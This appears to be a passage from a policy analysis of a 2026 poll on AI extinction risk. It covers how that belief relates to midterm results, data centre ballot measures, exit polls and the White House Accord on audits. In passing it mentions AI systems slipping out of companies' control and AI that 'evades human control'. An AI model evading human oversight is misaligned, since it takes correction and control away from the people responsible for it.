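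The groups that favour stricter rules did much better. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all eleven lost. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered.

Whether eleven defeats out of eleven is strong evidence depends on how likely those candidates were to lose anyway. If each had an even chance and the races were independent, all eleven would lose about once in 2,000 tries. If the national swing had already given each an 85% chance of losing, all eleven would lose about one time in six (0.85 to the power of 11). The races were also not independent, because one national mood affected them all. The record is therefore weak evidence about AI unless the groups chose opponents who had been expected to win.

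Newsweek's analysis of the defeated incumbents has a similar problem. The magazine rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. But Republicans were already much more favourable to data centres than Democrats, so a bad year for Republicans would unseat many boosters even if nobody based their vote on AI. A fairer test would compare the defeated Republicans with those who kept similar seats.

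Reason cites some evidence in the other direction. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Democrats may also have used the subject more in seats that were harder to win.

### Ballot measures and exit polls

Local ballot measures provide the clearest evidence of how people vote on data centres alone. Mills cites a count by the elections website Ballotpedia in which opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood in North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Reason, writing the day after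 the election, counted two exceptions.

The winning measures varied in strength. Edgewater in Florida wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry in Ohio set conditions for large data centre operators that seek tax breaks. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on such measures.

These 41 places don't represent the country, because local measures usually reach the ballot when somebody is already angry about a project. But national polls show the same opposition. In May, about seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

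People gave many reasons for opposing data centres, including electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When participants were told that data centres help run satellite navigation and Netflix, they replied that those services already worked fine. Their reply is similar to the phrase "good enough" in the Politico poll's answer about a pause.

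The exit polls suggest that disliking data centres often did not decide a vote. CBS News found that most opponents of local data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, which released the poll, had an interest in that result, and an advantage on an issue may not change votes.

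The economy better explains the national result. NBC's exit polls found that voters were most concerned about economic issues and strongly preferred Democrats on them (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). AI could still have contributed through the economy, because many people blame data centres for higher electricity prices. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, make a similar point about corruption and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

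### Why the election cannot test the 63%

Politicians and journalists interpret the result differently. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argues that voters backed limits on AI (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. That view fits the rankings better. Even if correct, none of these interpretations would show how many Americans think AI could destroy humanity.

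An election result is evidence for the 63% only if it would have been more likely with that figure correct than with it wrong. In terms of odds,

odds after the election = odds before × P(result if the 63% is right) / P(result if the 63% is wrong).

Suppose the true share of adults who see at least a moderate risk were 40%. Voters would still have been unhappy about prices, and Democrats would probably still have won. This outcome is therefore almost as likely at 40% as at 63%, so it hardly changes the odds. For the same reason, Cygnal's 1% is only weak evidence against the 63%. As The Argument's poll showed, a widespread fear can have little effect on people's priorities.

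Most Trump voters and most Harris voters held the belief, so which party won is a poor measure of how many people held it. The Politico poll also covered all adults, many of whom do not vote in midterm elections.

The ballot measures are more closely related to AI, but people were voting on data centres. They might support one for the tax revenue or oppose one because of the noise, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. Even a national referendum on pausing AI would measure support for that policy rather than belief in the risk, since some people who see a risk don't want a pause.

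## How Washington responded

Politico published the poll on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections. President Trump had already dismissed the warnings about extinction, and members of both parties had proposed laws to control advanced AI, so much of what looks like a reaction to the poll began before it.

### Trump and the race with China

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He said his priority was keeping the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), published on 11 September. Two days later, at his golf resort in Ireland, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said people raising such concerns were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins",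 Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also said the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

On 15 September, the last day of Public First's interviews, Trump was still calling AI a critical race against China (Feng and Martínez, 2026, *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears*). None of these statements can be a response to the poll, because Politico had not yet published it. The Express Tribune mentioned his dismissal in its report of the results, which could make it look like a response.

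Trump also argues that winning the race would help the country deal with the risks. This argument is stronger for the risk of misuse than for the risk of losing control of AI. A country with the best AI could keep it from hostile governments and use it for defence, but an AI system that nobody can control would endanger the winner too. In that case, a slowdown would help most if China joined it. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House later in September, and Superville and Tang expected him and Trump to discuss AI.

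### Bills written before the poll

Members of Congress had proposed at least five bills on advanced AI before 16 September.

| Date | Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require federal evaluation of powerful models before release, with steep daily fines |
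| Mid-2026 | A bill on frontier models | Members of both parties | Require safety reports and outside audits, with penalties of $1 million per violation |
| July 2026 | A broad AI framework | Senator Mark Warner (Democrat) | Require the government to test the most advanced models |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems |
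| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The first four rows draw on Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) and Representative Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu was responding to that incident rather than to public opinion, and said the attack showed the need for mandatory safeguards.

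Sanders made a similar argument. In early September, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, he said there was a frightening new story nearly every day about companies losing control of their technology. His office added that major AI companies had said they would pause if their systems became hard to operate safely, but had done nothing meaningful to back this up. On 10 September, six days before Politico's results came out, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported on a poll in which 68% of voters supported the Sanders–Casar bill.

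The bill would also ban systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would make some of today's AI illegal. If so, the bill goes further than the pause in the Politico poll, which would have let people keep the AI they already use.

### Republicans on both sides

Republicans had been divided over AI regulation since at least 2025. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted almost unanimously that summer to remove it from a budget bill. Hawley said at the time that "the status quo is not acceptable" and that AI corporations could do basically whatever they wanted. Outside Congress, Trump's ally Steve Bannon has joined Sanders in calling for federal action.

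By 14 September, some Republican candidates had also turned against data centre projects in their districts. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reported that CNN's polling analyst Harry Enten said Trump's net approval on AI (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) had fallen to minus 34, from about minus 25 in March. Among voters, 54% wanted congressional candidates to oppose data centres in their communities and 15% wanted candidates to support them. Enten advised Republicans to distance themselves from Trump on both AI and data centres.

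Enten cited public opinion, but not fear of extinction. A candidate who followed his advice would oppose a local data centre but could still support Trump's position on powerful AI.

### The two weeks after publication

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, gave the response closest to the poll. He said that "we need to pump the brakes" until rules are in place to stop AI from doing grave harm, and called for mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing. Common Dreams published his words on 16 September in an article about the 63% finding. He did not mention the poll or public opinion in the quoted remarks, and the article went online before 8 a.m. in Washington, so he may have spoken before he knew the results.

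His demand also differs from the poll's pause answer because it tied the slowdown to the condition of having rules in place. Warner's bill, from two months earlier, also included mandatory testing.

Politicians soon had other polls to consider. On 22 September, Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, and 11% said its impact was positive.

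Polls were mixed on which party would benefit from the issue. On 15 September, a New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, the only good result for Republicans in the poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats on AI and that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails. Fortune reported that an AP-NORC poll from the same period found little confidence in either party on AI.

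### The Accord, the order and the deadlines

Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, 13 days after Politico published the poll. That day he and the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements do not specify consequences for breaking them, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. Trump is not known to have cited the poll or public opinion in making his case for the Accord.

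An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order is binding on agencies, but this instruction does not change the legal definition of AI or what companies may build.

The new name could confuse later polls. The Sanders–Casar bill uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense, while the administration now uses nearly the same word for any chatbot. A month after the order, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Pollsters who ask about superintelligent AI now need to define the term in the question.

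On 3 December the White House set dates for some of the commitments, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The poll is not known to have played a role in this decision either.

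The promises are still voluntary, though the deadlines make it easier to see whether companies keep them. A company that misses a date may face embarrassment, and perhaps complaints from customers or investors that it misled them. The mid-2026 bill would fine companies $1 million per violation and have a federal centre license the auditors. The industry objected to what one critic called the bill's "aggressive auditing regime".

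Companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without an agreed set of controls to check. The audits' usefulness will depend partly on who chooses the auditors, what they may inspect and whether they can publish what they find.

### How voters rated the government

Reuters and Ipsos questioned registered voters over six days, ending on Monday 5 October. The interviews therefore began the day after the Accord. Reuters published the results on 7 October, and International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) and 商傳媒 reported these figures:

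| View | Registered voters |
|---|---|
| The Trump administration has not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 57% |
| Congress has not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 54% |
| AI is a threat to American workers | 84% |
| Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |
| Support limits on building data centres | 56% |

A third of Republicans thought the administration had not been serious enough. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

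商傳媒 does not give the number of respondents. If there were 1,000, the margin of error would be about 4 points after a typical allowance for weighting. The 57% critical of the administration would still be a majority at the low end of that margin, but the 54% critical of Congress would fall to about 50%.

These answers show that the Accord had not reassured most voters within its first week. Showing whether it had any effect would require an earlier poll with the same question, and many respondents had probably not heard of the Accord. The answers may also reflect general feelings about Trump. In *Trump and AI*, the online poll of 15–16 September, 19% of likely voters approved of his handling of AI policy, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure.

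The 62% who worried about humanity's future are close to Politico's 63%, though the questions and the groups surveyed differ. Voters worried more about jobs. More of them saw AI as a threat to American workers than saw foreign competition (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%) that way. A politician reading this poll would have more reason to talk about jobs than about extinction.

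A White House official responded that the administration's priority was a booming economy with more opportunities for workers, 商傳媒 reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI was important but was not most Americans' main concern and should not be. He was talking about public opinion, but not about the Politico poll.

### Advocates and their own polls

Neil Chilson made the clearest sceptical objection when he called the public's fear a technology panic, which implies that people are afraid but that their fear is unjustified.

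Most groups that want stricter rules had polls of their own. Gold reported on one for Alex Bores's new organisation a few hours before Politico's results came out. In that poll, Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. If the question used those words, the result means little, because few people would choose the billionaires. Bores had also joined other state lawmakers on 3 September in urging AI companies to slow down, according to Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026).

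The same poll found that AI ranked last among 13 issues voters said they cared about. This result deserves more trust than the line about billionaires, because an organisation founded to campaign on AI would have preferred the opposite result.

The most detailed of the advocates' polls is the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The institute favours mandatory safety standards over both a ban and no regulation. It made respondents choose between pairs of policies:

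| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The ban resembles a pause because it would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. It had 63% support when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The 42-point drop is the best evidence yet that many people choose a pause because the poll doesn't include rules they would prefer. The 48% in the Politico poll could also have been much lower if standards had been an option.

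In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, but agreeing did not require respondents to give anything up. When respondents had to choose between a similar ban and standards, only 21% chose the ban.

Campaigners for the Sanders–Casar bill could quote the survey's 82% or 63%, and opponents could quote its 21%. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for a ban, which fits both the evidence and the institute's own policy.

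A sponsor's interest matters most through the wording of the questions, which can usually shift a result more than hiding unfavourable polls can. If a group ran five identical polls of this size, each with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and published only the most favourable, it would inflate the result by about 2.5 points on average. Changing the alternative to a ban moved support by 42 points.

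Publishing the full wording lets readers check for this. The AI Policy Institute published its wording and tables, and disclosed that it used opt-in panels. That makes its poll easier to assess on this point than Politico's, although Politico has no declared position on AI regulation. Readers can see, for example, that the June survey's standards option listed protections against bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. This wording made the standards option easy to prefer, and it won 78% to 8%.

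The choice between required and voluntary review is a fairer test of current policy, since many people in the industry defend voluntary measures. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%. The Accord's audits differ from government review, but they are voluntary, so the administration chose the less popular approach if these results are roughly right. The institute's finding on state laws is also awkward for Cruz, since only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

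### After the election

After the Democrats' victory on 3 November, politicians began to cite public opinion more openly. Representative Lori Trahan based her case for AI rules on the election, not on the Politico poll. That month, Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported.

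Neither Casar nor Sanders is known to have relied on the poll for these later statements. Casar's narrower proposal targets the danger Amodei described in September more closely than a general pause would, and it may be easier to pass. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Did the poll influence policy?

On 13 September Trump said the warnings were about things that would not happen. Politico published the poll after that, and on 29 September he signed an agreement on safety with the companies. The results may have persuaded the White House that doing nothing was risky so close to an election, but the timing alone gives little reason to believe they did.

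But several other things could explain the Accord equally well:

- The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower progress, which made it easier to get companies to sign.
- The Hugging Face incident had already led to a bill in Congress.
- Trump's ratings on AI had been falling since March.
- At least five other polls that touched on AI came out between 10 and 22 September.

An earlier executive order, issued on 2 June, modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models while keeping the administration's general preference for light regulation, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*.

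The Accord's terms suggest that the poll did not shape them. Public First's respondents preferred a pause to continuing, but the Accord contains no pause. Its independent audits resemble the mid-2026 bill and Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, both of which came before 16 September. The poll may still have prompted the White House to act, but it would not explain why the White House chose this milder measure.

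| Date in 2026 | Step | What the person or government cited |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Van Hollen asks to "pump the brakes" | Neither the poll nor public opinion, in the words quoted |
| 29 September | The Accord and the executive order | Neither, as far as is known |
| October | Kokotajlo says AI is not most people's main concern | Public opinion in general |
| November | Trahan calls for AI rules | Public opinion in general |
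| November | Casar makes a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority | Neither, as far as is known |
| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | Neither, as far as is known |
| Early December | Sanders calls AI a national emergency | Neither, as far as is known |

A poll can influence a politician who never mentions it, so silence is only weak evidence that it had no effect. Drafts and internal messages would be better evidence. If officials were already drafting the Accord in August, the poll cannot have caused it. If they discussed the 63% in a memo from the week of 16 September and then changed their plans, the case for influence would be strong. It would also be evidence of influence if a member of Congress switched from opposing strict rules to supporting them after the poll and named it as the reason, though politicians sometimes cite polls to justify what they had already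 decided.

Researchers could also run an experiment by sending the results to a random half of congressional offices and checking whether those members later supported AI bills more often than the rest. There is no such comparison group for September because every office could read the same news.

Even a House member eager to follow voters would have learned little about their own district from this poll, because it had 2,064 respondents, an average of fewer than five for each of the 435 districts.
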